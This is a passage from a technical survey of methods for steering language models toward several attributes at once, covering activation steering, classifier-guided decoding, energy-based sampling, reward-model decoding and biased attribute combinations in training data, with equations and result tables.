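Van der Weij and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward or away from five behaviors: agreeableness, wealth seeking, political sycophancy, opposition to immigration, and myopia (a preference for smaller, immediate rewards). The model answered two-option questions, and the score was how often it chose the option that matched the behavior.

They merged the five directions into one vector in eight ways. They took either the sum or the mean, with or without weighting each direction by the strength that had worked best for it alone, and then added or subtracted the result. At layer 15, only myopia changed substantially as intended, and even then subtracting the weighted sum made the model more myopic instead of less. Steering for wealth seeking lost most of its effect, and steering on immigration tended to have the opposite of the intended effect. Some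 merged vectors made the model give nearly the same answer to every question. Taking the mean of five directions leaves each with a fifth of its strength, which explains some of the weak effects but not the reversed ones.

They then added each direction at a different layer, from 11 to 15, all with the same strength. Myopia and wealth seeking responded about as well as when steered alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded less, and erratically. Sycophancy had hardly responded even when steered alone. At a strength of 1, the model's accuracy in predicting the next token of ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

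Kang and colleagues conclude that plain addition can work when each direction has its own layer and strength. To get short answers in another language from Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language direction at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness direction at layer 14 with strength 6. They tested four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 70 English questions, with nine target languages.

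This combination worked for many of the languages, and best on Qwen2.5-14B. But on average it generally did worse than written instructions, and its success varied more from one language to another. One answer that they list as a success was short and incomplete. Asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is, the model replied in ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infection and that no infection means no illness and no pain, but it didn't mention herd immunity.

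The language and conciseness directions were nearly perpendicular at all depths, with a slight positive cosine in late layers. This overlap was larger for languages that take more tokens to write, so it may partly reflect text length. Kang and colleagues suggest that the overlap made combining the directions less reliable, and they conjecture that directions may have to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. But they added the directions at earlier layers than those where the overlap appeared, so the cosine at the steered layers can't explain the variation in reliability.

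Directions for different languages overlapped far more, with cosines of about 0.6 to 1.0 in early layers. Each direction was the average activation for one language minus the average for English, so they all shared the English term. Even if three averages are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting one of them from the other two gives directions with a cosine of 0.5.

The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions do, since both got better results from adding directions at separate layers than the first got from adding a merged vector. But they don't show that giving each direction its own layer and strength is enough in general. A direction added at layer 6 largely stays in the residual stream, so it is still present when another is added at layer 14.

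### Gates and directions trained together

A fixed strength applies the same push to every token, whether or not it needs one. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, instead train a gate for each attribute, along with the directions themselves. Their method, MAT-Steer, replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h+\sum_t G_t(h)\,\theta_t,\qquad G_t(h)=\sigma(w_t\cdot h+b_t),$$

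and then rescales the result to the length of the original activation. Here $\theta_t$ is the direction for attribute $t$, and $\sigma$ keeps the gate between 0 and 1. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for reducing bias should be nearly open at "harmed" and nearly shut at "the".

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_1\sum_{t,\,h\in+}G_t(h)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{t,\,h\in-}|G_t(h)|+\lambda_3\sum_{t\ne t'}\cos^2(\theta_t,\theta_{t'}).$$

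The first term makes steered activations from bad answers resemble activations from good ones. It compares the two distributions as wholes, so it doesn't need paired good and bad answers to the same question. The second term closes the gates on text that already has the attribute (marked +), and the third keeps most gates near zero on the remaining text (marked −). The last term pushes the steering directions toward right angles with each other.

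Nguyen and colleagues added directions for truthfulness, toxicity and bias to Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The model's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test, and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test. These scores were higher than those of all nine methods used for comparison, including low-rank fine-tuning. However, each test measures only one attribute, so the results don't show how often an answer would be both truthful and unbiased.

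Keeping gates shut improved accuracy on the truthfulness test more than keeping directions perpendicular did. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points without the second term and 3.9 without the third, which both keep gates shut. It fell by 2.3 points without the last term, which keeps the directions perpendicular.

### Recomputing directions from a classifier

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, store no directions at all. Their method, K-Steering, trains one small neural network to recognize all the attributes from an activation. During generation, the program moves the activation in whatever direction raises the scores of the requested ones:

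$$h\leftarrow h-\alpha\nabla_h\mathcal L,\qquad \mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}g_t(h).$$

$T$ is the set of requested attributes and $g_t(h)$ is the network's score for attribute $t$, before any softmax. The network is nonlinear, so the gradient depends on the current activation. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so one step of K-Steering also averages one direction per attribute, and those directions can cancel. Taking several smaller steps lets the program recompute the directions between steps, but the computation grows with the number of steps.

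Oozeer and colleagues measured success by training a second classifier on the model's final layer and recording how much steering raised the probabilities of the requested tones. On OLMo-2-7B, the average rise was 0.37 for one tone, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three. Averaging stored directions instead gave 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. Some of the decline comes from the measure itself. The probabilities of all the tones sum to one, so three requested tones can average at most a third each.

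The evidence from the generated text is weaker. Oozeer and colleagues chose the combinations where the classifier's scores for K-Steering and averaged directions differed most, and had a language model judge the outputs. The judge agreed with the classifier on which method was better in 10 of 15 cases. With three attributes, it agreed in only two of five.

### Rotating an activation instead of adding to it

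Adding vectors usually makes an activation longer, and the effect builds up over many layers. Ghasemi and colleagues avoid this by rotating part of the activation. ORBIT first finds a small subspace that contains the directions of all the requested attributes, plus one further direction for each. It then splits the activation into $h_{\text{in}}$, the part inside this subspace, and $h_\perp$, the rest. If several attributes need correction, it computes

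$$g_k=\max(0,\,-h\cdot d_k),\qquad r=\sum_kg_kd_k,\qquad h\leftarrow\lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}+h_\perp .$$

The gate $g_k$ is zero when the activation already points toward attribute $k$, and grows as the activation points further away. For example, if two attribute directions are perpendicular and $h_{\text{in}}$ is (−3, −4), the gates are 3 and 4. The rotated part is then (3, 4), which points toward both attributes and has the same length as $h_{\text{in}}$, 5. Rotation has little effect when $h_{\text{in}}$ is short, so an optional step then adds a small extra push.

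None of this requires training, so adding an attribute takes only new averages and some recalibration. But $r$ is a weighted sum of directions that may overlap. If one attribute is far from its target, its direction can dominate the sum and turn the activation away from another attribute's target. ORBIT steers at every layer, so steering at later layers may correct this.

Average scores can hide that one attribute improved at the expense of another. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore also report a geometric gain, which is the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes, with a minus sign unless every attribute improved. If one attribute gains 4 points and another loses 1, the average gain is 1.5 but the geometric gain is −2. The table gives their results for conversational tones on Llama-3.2-3B, scored out of 10 by a GPT model.

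| Method | Score, two tones | Geometric gain, two tones | Score, three tones | Geometric gain, three tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.06 | – | 5.22 | – |
| Added directions | 5.72 | 0.44 | 5.49 | −0.13 |
| K-Steering | 4.91 | −0.12 | 4.96 | −0.06 |
| ORBIT | 5.94 | 0.81 | 5.79 | 0.02 |

ORBIT was the only method with a positive geometric gain in every test, but its gain with three tones on this model was barely above zero. On the two larger models, plain addition had slightly higher average scores than ORBIT for three tones. ORBIT's advantage was clearer for personality traits. With two traits on Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 4.03, compared with 2.50 for plain addition.

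### Combining at the input

Radevski and colleagues train an "and" vector that combines behaviors at the input instead of in the activations, so the model's attention layers process the combination much as they would a written request.

Radevski and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on pairs of behaviors that included one missing from the training data for the trained "and". The joint success rate was 76.9% with the trained "and", 71.8% with written instructions, and 0.5% with added steering directions. The text from added directions was mostly broken, scoring 1.1 on a quality scale from 1 to 5.

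The 0.5% reflects the strictness of the requests as well as interference. Some requests, for example, set an exact range of word counts, and earlier work had found that steering directions handle such strict requests poorly even one at a time. The trained "and" didn't clearly outperform instructions on every model. On Llama3-8B, it reached 67.0% on pairs with new behaviors, compared with 67.8% for instructions and 76.3% for both together.

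The penalty that keeps the "and" vector at right angles to the behavior vectors mattered most when training started from the embedding of the ordinary word "and". On Qwen3-4B, it raised success on pairs with new behaviors from 55.2% to 70.8% and left success on familiar pairs at 94.2%, so it helped the vector generalize beyond the combinations in its training data.

### Training the gates for each combination

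Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep the directions fixed and train only the gates. They compute each direction as a difference of averages, from 900 texts with the attribute and 900 without it. For languages, the second set mixes the eight other languages in their study, so that the direction doesn't just separate English from everything else. They then steer at every layer $\ell$, because later layers can partly undo a change made at only one:

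$$\alpha_\ell^{(a)}=w_\ell^{(a)}\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell^{(a)},\qquad h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\sum_a\alpha_\ell^{(a)}d_\ell^{(a)} .$$

Here $\alpha_\ell^{(a)}$ is the strength for attribute $a$, and the vector $w_\ell^{(a)}$ and the number $b_\ell^{(a)}$ define its gate. The gate's value is not limited to a fixed range, so it can be negative, which subtracts the direction.

Each gate first trains alone on 60 examples, using the next-token loss on text with the desired attribute. An added penalty pulls the gate's output toward a constant strength that suits the model, which keeps that output from shrinking to almost zero.

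Gates trained this way can interfere even if their directions are perpendicular. Suppose direction B was added to the residual stream at an earlier layer with strength $\alpha_B$. If we ignore any processing in between, this changes gate A's output by $\alpha_B\,(w_A\cdot d_B)$. The overlap between A's gate vector and B's direction, $w_A\cdot d_B$, can be large even when $d_A\cdot d_B=0$. For example, if $w_A\cdot d_B=-0.5$ and $\alpha_B=3$, A's strength falls from 2 to 0.5.

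Joint training starts from the single gates and adjusts every gate in the combination while all the directions are active. The training texts must have all the requested attributes. On Llama-3.1-8B, joint gates scored 83.2 when they started from the single gates and 72.1 when they started from random numbers. Sequential training keeps the first gate fixed and adapts only the second.

Gurgurov and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They paired nine languages with 14 behavioral directions, such as funny or serious and formal or informal, for a total of 126 combinations. The score is a harmonic mean of the success rates for language and behavior, usually with a relevance rating as well.

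| Method | One attribute | Language and behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Gates trained jointly | – | 82.5 |
| Gates trained in sequence | – | 78.3 |
| Written instructions | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | – | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | – | 43.2 |

Separately trained gates lost 19.3 points when combined, while jointly trained gates ended 1.6 points below the score for single attributes. Jointly trained gates also scored much more evenly across languages, between 79.7 and 85.3, whereas constant strengths scored between 26.5 for Arabic and 70.6 for English. With three attributes, jointly trained gates still scored at least 80 on every model.

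A low rate lowers a harmonic mean more than it lowers an ordinary average, but the harmonic mean doesn't measure how often a single answer has all the desired attributes. Suppose half of a system's answers are in German, the other half are funny, and all are relevant. The rates are 50%, 50% and 100%, so their harmonic mean is 60%, even though no answer is both funny and in German.

ORBIT and K-Steering both scored lower here than steering with constant strengths, although each had beaten plain addition in most of its own paper's tests. Gurgurov and colleagues also tried to reproduce MAT-Steer but found it hard to tune, and steering for the second attribute often had little visible effect. They caution that this doesn't show the method is ineffective in general. Rankings of steering methods evidently depend heavily on the attributes and the tuning.

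### What the joint gates learn

The directions in these tests were already nearly perpendicular, so changing their angles could have recovered little of the loss. Joint training changed the strengths instead. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average product of two gates' sizes rose from 0.08 to 0.46, so they acted strongly at the same places more often. They had the same sign in 39% of cases, down from 71%. The gates often subtracted one direction where they added the other, which no pair of positive constants can do.

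Gurgurov and colleagues also report that the directions canceled each other less after joint training. They divide the length of the combined change by the sum of the two separate lengths, and this ratio rose from 0.765 to 0.793. But for perpendicular directions, the ratio depends mostly on how unequal their strengths are, going from 0.71 when the strengths are equal to 0.79 when one is three times the other. The small rise may therefore be unrelated to cancellation.

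### Costs of steering with joint gates

Constant strengths also damaged the models' knowledge far more than joint gates did. On two Llama models, average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with joint gates for two attributes, and 41.6% with constant strengths. With constant strengths, the smaller model scored 51.2% and the larger one 32.0%, close to the 31% or so expected from guessing. Joint gates still lowered accuracy by nearly seven points, compared with 2.6 for a single gate.

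The gates also depended on the languages in their training data. On questions in seven input languages they had not trained on, including Hindi and Greek, joint gates scored 68 for combinations of language and style, while written instructions scored 79.

Training the gates took about four and a half minutes per pair on an A100 graphics processor, or roughly nine and a half hours per model for all 126 pairs, not counting the search for good training settings. Each new combination needs its own training run and example texts that show all of its attributes together. Radevski and colleagues' "and" vector needs neither for a new combination, though it works less reliably when a behavior was missing from its training data.

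## Combining attributes in the output probabilities

When control modules act at the output, separate models estimate how well each candidate token fits each requested attribute. The program then multiplies the language model's probabilities by these estimates.

### The product rule

Let $x$ be a finished text, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the requested attributes. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x\mid a_1,a_2)=\frac{p(x)\,p(a_1,a_2\mid x)}{p(a_1,a_2)} .$$

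The denominator is the same for every text, so it can be ignored when comparing texts. If the attributes are independent given the text, the other term splits in two:

$$p(x\mid a_1,a_2)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(a_1\mid x)\,p(a_2\mid x).$$

The language model supplies the first factor. Two classifiers supply the others, and each can train on data for a single aspect.

The independence assumption is mild for finished texts. It requires only that, once someone has read a text, learning that it is positive gives them no more information about whether it concerns business. The two attributes may still be correlated across texts.

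But a language model writes one token at a time. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply the rule at each step:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a_1,a_2)\;\propto\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,p(a_1\mid x_{\le t})\,p(a_2\mid x_{\le t}).$$

The assumption is now much stronger, because the rest of the text has not been written yet. Suppose that after one candidate token, half of the likely continuations are positive and half are about business, but only a tenth are both. The product of the two probabilities is 0.25, while the true chance of both is 0.1. After another candidate, 40% of the continuations are positive, and the same 40% are about business. The product is 0.16, while the true chance is 0.4. The rule favors the first token, although the second is four times as likely to lead to a text with both attributes.

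### One step with three tokens

Even when the assumption holds, multiplying has a side effect. Take three candidate tokens, where the first suits only the second attribute and the third suits only the first:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First classifier | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second classifier | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Combined probability | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
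| Combined, both classifiers cubed | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

For the middle token, the product is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. The three products sum to 0.138, and dividing by this sum raises the middle token's probability from 0.30 to 0.54. Cubing the classifier probabilities, a common way to strengthen control, raises it to 0.90.

Whether this is a good choice depends on what 0.5 means. If the classifiers predict the attributes of the finished text, the middle token gives a 25% chance of getting both attributes, compared with 9% for the others. If they score only the words so far, 0.5 may mean that the token expresses neither attribute, and a program that keeps choosing such tokens will produce bland text.

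Strong control can also make the text less fluent. If both classifiers' probabilities are cubed, a token rated 0.99 by both gains a factor of about 1,300 over a token rated 0.3 by both. The higher-rated token can end up more probable even if the language model alone gives it a thousandth of the other's probability.

### Forecasting the rest of the text

The probability the rule needs is a sum over everything the model might still write:

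$$p(a\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_{x_{>t}}p(a\mid x_{\le t},x_{>t})\,p(x_{>t}\mid x_{\le t}).$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations. A classifier trained only on complete reviews doesn't estimate the sum over continuations. It might rate "The film starts slowly, but" as negative, although the last word suggests that praise is coming.

Yang and Klein therefore train their classifiers on every beginning of each training text, labeled with the attribute of the whole text. They tested this on the second line of a rhyming couplet, which had to keep the meter, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. Three separately trained predictors, combined by the product rule, met all three conditions 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned for all three together. Shakespeare's own lines scored 45%, because the automatic checker was strict.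 But meter, rhyme and punctuation are roughly independent, which makes them easier to combine than "positive" and "business".

Such a predictor also learns how texts usually continue, not how they continue when a second classifier is steering them.

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) computes the sum exactly, but over futures predicted by a simpler model, a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. The hidden Markov model moves through a limited set of hidden states, and each token depends only on the current state, so a program can add up the possibilities state by state instead of text by text. The classifier has to be simple too. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of the tokens in a text, so it can't account for "not" reversing the meaning of "good".

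On GPT2-large and Gemma 2B, this added about 10% to generation time, and fitting a classifier for a new attribute took seconds. Weng and colleagues combine attributes by multiplying the separate forecasts, which again assumes that the attributes are independent in the remaining text. Their method could avoid this assumption by multiplying each token's two weights first and then computing a single sum, which would forecast how often both attributes occur in the same continuation.

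### Gradients and class-conditional models

PPLM, the method from *Plug and Play Language Models*, follows the product rule but changes the network's internal state. At every token, it computes the gradient of $\log p(a\mid x)$ with respect to the stored keys and values of the earlier text. It usually makes 3 to 10 shifts to these keys and values in the direction that raises $\log p(a\mid x)$, then recomputes the next-token probabilities. With several attributes, the log-probabilities add, so their gradients also add and can partly cancel.

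These shifts soon produce unrealistic text if nothing limits them. PPLM therefore penalizes departures from the original model's predictions and blends the new probabilities with the original ones before sampling a token.

PPLM's sentiment classifier evaluates text only one token ahead. Human raters found the requested sentiment in 39.6% of texts when PPLM used gradients alone, and in 73.7% when it also generated several complete texts and kept the one its classifier rated highest.

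Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid gradients by using a smaller language model trained with control codes, much like CTRL. The program runs it once with the desired code $c$ and once with the opposite code $\bar c$. If both codes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns the results into a classification:

$$p(c\mid x_{\le t})=\frac{p(x_{\le t}\mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{p(x_{\le t}\mid c)^{\alpha/t}+p(x_{\le t}\mid\bar c)^{\alpha/t}} .$$

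The exponent contains a learned scale $\alpha$ and corrects for the length $t$ of the text. Two runs score every token in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate token. As with contrastive prefixes, words common to all film reviews mostly cancel out.

GeDi then raises this probability to a power greater than 1, multiplies it by the large model's probability, and discards many of the tokens that suit the attribute poorly. With GPT2-XL, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT2-XL alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

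Combining GeDi's guides can also weaken control over an attribute and raise perplexity. When Huang and colleagues used it to control both the sentiment and cuisine of restaurant reviews, success on sentiment stayed at 99.5%, but success on cuisine fell from 97.3% to 51.4%. Perplexity rose from 364 to 617.

The result may be so lopsided because a factor in the product affects the choice of token only as far as it varies between tokens. If the sentiment guide's ratings range from 0.01 to 0.99 and the topic guide's from 0.4 to 0.6, the sentiment guide will determine nearly every choice. Huang and colleagues don't report these ranges.

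The 99.5% figure is itself doubtful, because human raters gave the same system 1.67 out of 5 for sentiment, the lowest of three systems. Huang and colleagues suggest that GeDi often wrote disfluent sentences with ambivalent sentiment. A pull toward middle tokens could explain this, but so could garbled text that a classifier happens to label with the intended sentiment.

### Revising whole sentences

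Two other methods avoid forecasts by working on a complete sentence from the start. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, give each sentence $X$ an energy, the weighted sum of scores from separate models:

$$E(X)=\sum_i\alpha_iE_i(X),\qquad p(X)\propto e^{-E(X)} .$$

One score comes from BERT and measures fluency, and another might be $-\log p(\text{positive}\mid X)$. Adding the scores with weights $\alpha_i$ amounts to the product rule with the weights as exponents, as with MacLaSa's energies.

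The program can't draw sentences from this distribution directly. It starts with the opening followed by blanks, picks a position at random, and has BERT propose a token for it. It accepts the change from $X$ to $X'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{e^{-E(X')}\,q(x_i)}{e^{-E(X)}\,q(x_i')}\right),$$

where $q$ is BERT's probability for the old token $x_i$ or the new token $x_i'$ at that position. If BERT considers both equally likely, the program always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises it by 1 about 37% of the time. It goes through all the positions 8 to 15 times.

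The sampler can use any existing classifier, because the classifier is only applied to whole sentences. But generating a 20-token text took 8 seconds, compared with 16 for PPLM and 0.4 for FUDGE, and the length has to be set in advance. The sampler also exploits its classifier's mistakes. In a sentiment test with 20-token texts, the classifier used for generation classified 96.3% of them as having the right sentiment, while an independent one did so for only 65.9%.

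Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, object to weighted sums. With fixed weights, they argue, the optimization often improves one score while neglecting another, especially when the scores have different scales. Their method, MUCOCO, treats each attribute as a condition to meet:

$$\min_y\;-\log p(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(y)\le\epsilon_i .$$

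For example, $f_i$ could be $-\log p(\text{positive}\mid y)$ and $\epsilon_i$ could be 0.69, which requires a probability of at least 50%. Each condition has a multiplier that grows while the text violates the condition and shrinks back to zero once the text satisfies it. An attribute that the text already has therefore stops influencing the text, whereas the product rule keeps raising the probability of tokens that suit that attribute.

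To use gradients, MUCOCO represents each position in the sentence as a probability distribution over the vocabulary. It adjusts all the distributions together for 100 steps, then takes the most probable token at each position. Decoding about 1,200 sentences took 90 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for FUDGE with one condition and 2 to 5 minutes for ordinary decoding.

Adding one condition can still make another harder to meet. When Kumar and colleagues translated informal French subtitles and required formal English, 30% of the translations were formal. When they also required similarity to the French, this fell to 23%, though BLEU rose from 37.5 to 39.8.

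### Four methods on three aspects

Gu and colleagues ran all four methods on their test of sentiment, topic and non-toxicity:

| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 64.7% | 63.5% | 84.9% | 71.0% | 62.6 |
| GeDi | 76.1% | 73.8% | 94.2% | 81.4% | 116.6 |
| MUCOCO | 65.0% | 67.2% | 89.5% | 73.9% | 405.6 |
| Mix and Match | 73.5% | 69.9% | 95.8% | 79.7% | 63.0 |

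GeDi had the best control of the four methods, but its perplexity was nearly twice PPLM's. When it controlled several attributes at once, its average success on topics was about 9 points lower than when it controlled topic alone, a much smaller drop than on restaurant reviews. The intersection search in latent space had higher average success and lower perplexity than all four.

Gu and colleagues attribute MUCOCO's perplexity to the fact that it doesn't generate text from left to right, which they consider unsuitable for generating text from scratch. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mix and Match doesn't generate from left to right either. But Mix and Match changes one token at a time, and only to tokens that BERT proposes for the surrounding words, whereas MUCOCO updates every position at once. MUCOCO's approach may work better in translation, where the source sentence determines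 most of the content.

### Reward models on newer language models

Recent work mostly uses reward models instead of attribute classifiers, and controls for goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness instead of sentiment and topic. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which one reward model per goal scores the partial text at each token and the user sets a weight for each goal. If each reward represents $\log p(a\mid x)$, adding the weighted rewards to the language model's log-probabilities gives the product rule with the weights as exponents.

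Other methods combine complete language models. *LLMdoctor* (2026) describes multi-objective decoding (MOD), which trains a separate model for each goal and mixes their predictions at every token. Mixing gives different results from multiplying. In the three-token example, applying each classifier alone and averaging the two results gives 0.43, 0.32 and 0.25. The middle token's probability barely rises, and most of the tokens drawn suit only one of the attributes.

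*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) chooses between longer pieces of text instead of single tokens. At each step, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct generates seven candidate continuations. Three low-rank updates to the larger Qwen2.5-7B then score each candidate for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each update is trained on human preferences for one of these goals, and its score is the average amount by which it raises the log-probability of the candidate's tokens.

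The program normalizes the seven scores for each goal by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then adds the normalized scores using the user's weights. It compares candidates in pairs over five rounds, also taking into account the probability the smaller model assigns to each one. It then draws the winner at random, with higher-rated candidates more likely to be chosen.

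Karmakar and colleagues tested seven weight settings on 120 prompts each, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without steering | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best of several whole answers | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
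| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS (rewards guide each token) | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

Swiss-Knife had the best combined score at every setting of the weights. MOD was the safest, but it refused two thirds of the prompts. The comparison doesn't include the 3-billion-parameter model on its own, so some of Swiss-Knife's advantage over the unsteered 7-billion-parameter model may come from the candidates rather than from how it chooses between them.

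The harmlessness scores varied about six times as much between candidates as the honesty scores did, so with equal weights and no normalization, honesty would have had only about 9% of the influence. On half of the prompts, turning normalization off lowered honesty from 0.660 to 0.414 and quality from 0.792 to 0.596, but left safety about the same. But when all seven candidates are almost equally honest, normalization divides by a tiny standard deviation, which turns trivial differences into large ones.

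The user's weights had little effect. Giving all the weight to honesty produced an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 reached with some mixed weights. Across the seven settings, the combined score varied by 0.028, while the unsteered model's score varied by 0.030 even though that model ignores the weights.

Changing the weights adds no time, and swapping in a different update takes 0.05 milliseconds. But scoring seven candidates against three goals slowed generation from 24.5 to 2.13 tokens per second. With one goal, the speed was 4.83 tokens per second, so adding goals slows generation further.

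## Attribute combinations that are rare or missing in the training data

A request for two attributes can fail because the control modules interfere with each other, as when two prefixes compete for attention. It can also fail because the training data contains few examples of text with both attributes, such as cheerful business news, for the system to learn from. Keeping the modules apart addresses only the first problem, and adding examples of the rare combination addresses only the second.

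### Telling scarcity from interference

If interference were the only cause, a "business" module should lose about as much beside "negative" as beside "positive". The detailed results of Gu and colleagues show large differences instead. These are success rates on topic, with one attribute requested and with a sentiment added:

| Topic | GeDi, alone | GeDi, negative | GeDi, positive | Prefix, alone | Contrastive prefixes, negative | Contrastive prefixes, positive | Search, negative | Search, positive |
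|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 73.4% | 80.0% | 61.4% | 74.5% | 80.6% | 64.8% | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Sports | 85.7% | 74.8% | 74.3% | 85.3% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 86.6% |
| Business | 75.7% | 75.7% | 54.3% | 93.5% | 79.2% | 41.7% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Technology | 98.0% | 80.1% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 98.0% | 96.1% |

World and business news tends to be negative, and all three methods did better on these topics when the request was for negative text. GeDi's success rate on "business" did not fall when the topic was combined with "negative", but it fell 21.4 points when combined with "positive". On "world", adding "negative" raised success above the rate for the topic alone. Interference can't easily explain this improvement, but the correlation between topic and sentiment can, because asking for negative text makes world news more likely.

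Scarcity doesn't fully explain the poor results. Negative business text is plentiful, but when contrastive prefixes were used to generate it, only 56.0% of the texts were negative, compared with 88.4% for a "negative" prefix alone. So at most 56.0% had both attributes, not far above the maximum of 41.7% for positive business text.

Gu and colleagues say the intersection search succeeds on positive business text because a few training sentences have both attributes. The search therefore needs at least some such sentences.

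Sentiment is also correlated with toxicity. Of the negative text the search generated about world affairs, sports or technology, 80.2% to 84.1% was non-toxic, depending on the topic, compared with at least 94.5% for positive text on any topic. Insults and harsh reviews share words such as "stupid" and "garbage", so moving toward "negative" tends to make toxic wording more likely. Negative business text was an exception, at 96.8% non-toxic, possibly because it imitates news reports, which can describe losses and layoffs without insulting anyone.

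A model with no control modules shows a similar pattern. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, prompted a 2023 version of ChatGPT with written instructions and examples of each attribute. Its success rate on "business" was 86.0% for negative text and 70.5% for positive text. Interference between modules can't explain this difference, because the model had none. The grader may explain part of it. The topic classifier was trained on AG News, where business news leans negative, so it may sometimes fail to recognize positive business text. The same bias could affect every row of the table above.

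### Building vectors for the missing half

Liu and colleagues propose MAGIC, a method meant to break such correlations inside a latent space. It builds on the autoencoder of Gu and colleagues and creates counterfactual vectors, which represent a sentence as it would be if one of its attributes were different.

News stories have topic labels but no sentiment labels, so a classifier first guesses each story's sentiment. Two small networks then split the encoder's output for story $i$ into a part for topic and a part for sentiment. The story's latent vector is their sum, and a counterfactual vector takes its sentiment part from a story $j$ with the opposite sentiment:

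$$Z_i=h_i^{\text{topic}}+h_i^{\text{sent}},\qquad \bar Z_i=h_i^{\text{topic}}+h_j^{\text{sent}}.$$

Suppose a gloomy story about a bank has the topic part (2, 0) and the sentiment part (0, −1), so its vector is (2, −1). Replacing the sentiment part with (0, 1), from a cheerful match report, gives (2, 1), which should represent a cheerful story about a bank.

The swap works only if each part carries its own attribute and nothing else. Three losses encourage this:

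1. A classifier must be able to recognize the topic from the topic part and the sentiment from the sentiment part.
2. The decoder must still rebuild the bank story when its sentiment part comes from a gloomy story on another topic. If sentiment parts contained information about topics, this swap would make reconstruction harder.
3. After a swap to the opposite sentiment, the new vector must lie close to the average of the real stories with that topic and that sentiment.

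During training, the classification and gap losses use both the real and the counterfactual vectors. If 70% of business stories are negative, at −1 on a sentiment axis, and 30% are positive, at +1, their center is at −0.4. The counterfactuals have the opposite sentiments, so their center is at +0.4, and the center of the combined set is 0. As a result, the gap loss no longer pulls a mostly negative group of business stories toward the film reviews. MAGIC also resamples the data, pairing each story it draws with one on the same topic that has the opposite sentiment.

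At generation, the method instead deliberately creates a correlation. For a positive business text, it gives the business stories positive sentiment parts, so that vectors near the target become common, and then runs a version of the intersection search. This step mattered more than the balancing in training. On skewed data, average success was 92.6% with the full method, 86.9% with no new vectors at generation, and 87.8% when generation used equal numbers for every combination. Leaving the counterfactual vectors out of training reduced success to 90.5%, and leaving out resampling as well reduced it to 88.5%.

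### What happens when the data become more skewed

To test the effect of scarcity directly, Liu and colleagues made 70% of the stories on each topic negative and 30% positive. They compared this with what they call the balanced sample used by Gu and colleagues, though that sample probably also leans negative on business and world news. The figures are average success over sentiment, topic and non-toxicity.

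| Method | Original sample | 70% negative | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 92.9% | 92.6% | −0.3 |
| PriorControl | 92.2% | 86.2% | −6.0 |
| MacLaSa | 88.2% | 84.7% | −3.5 |
| Intersection search | 87.4% | 83.8% | −3.6 |
| LatentOps | 85.5% | 82.8% | −2.7 |
| GeDi | 81.4% | 82.3% | +0.9 |

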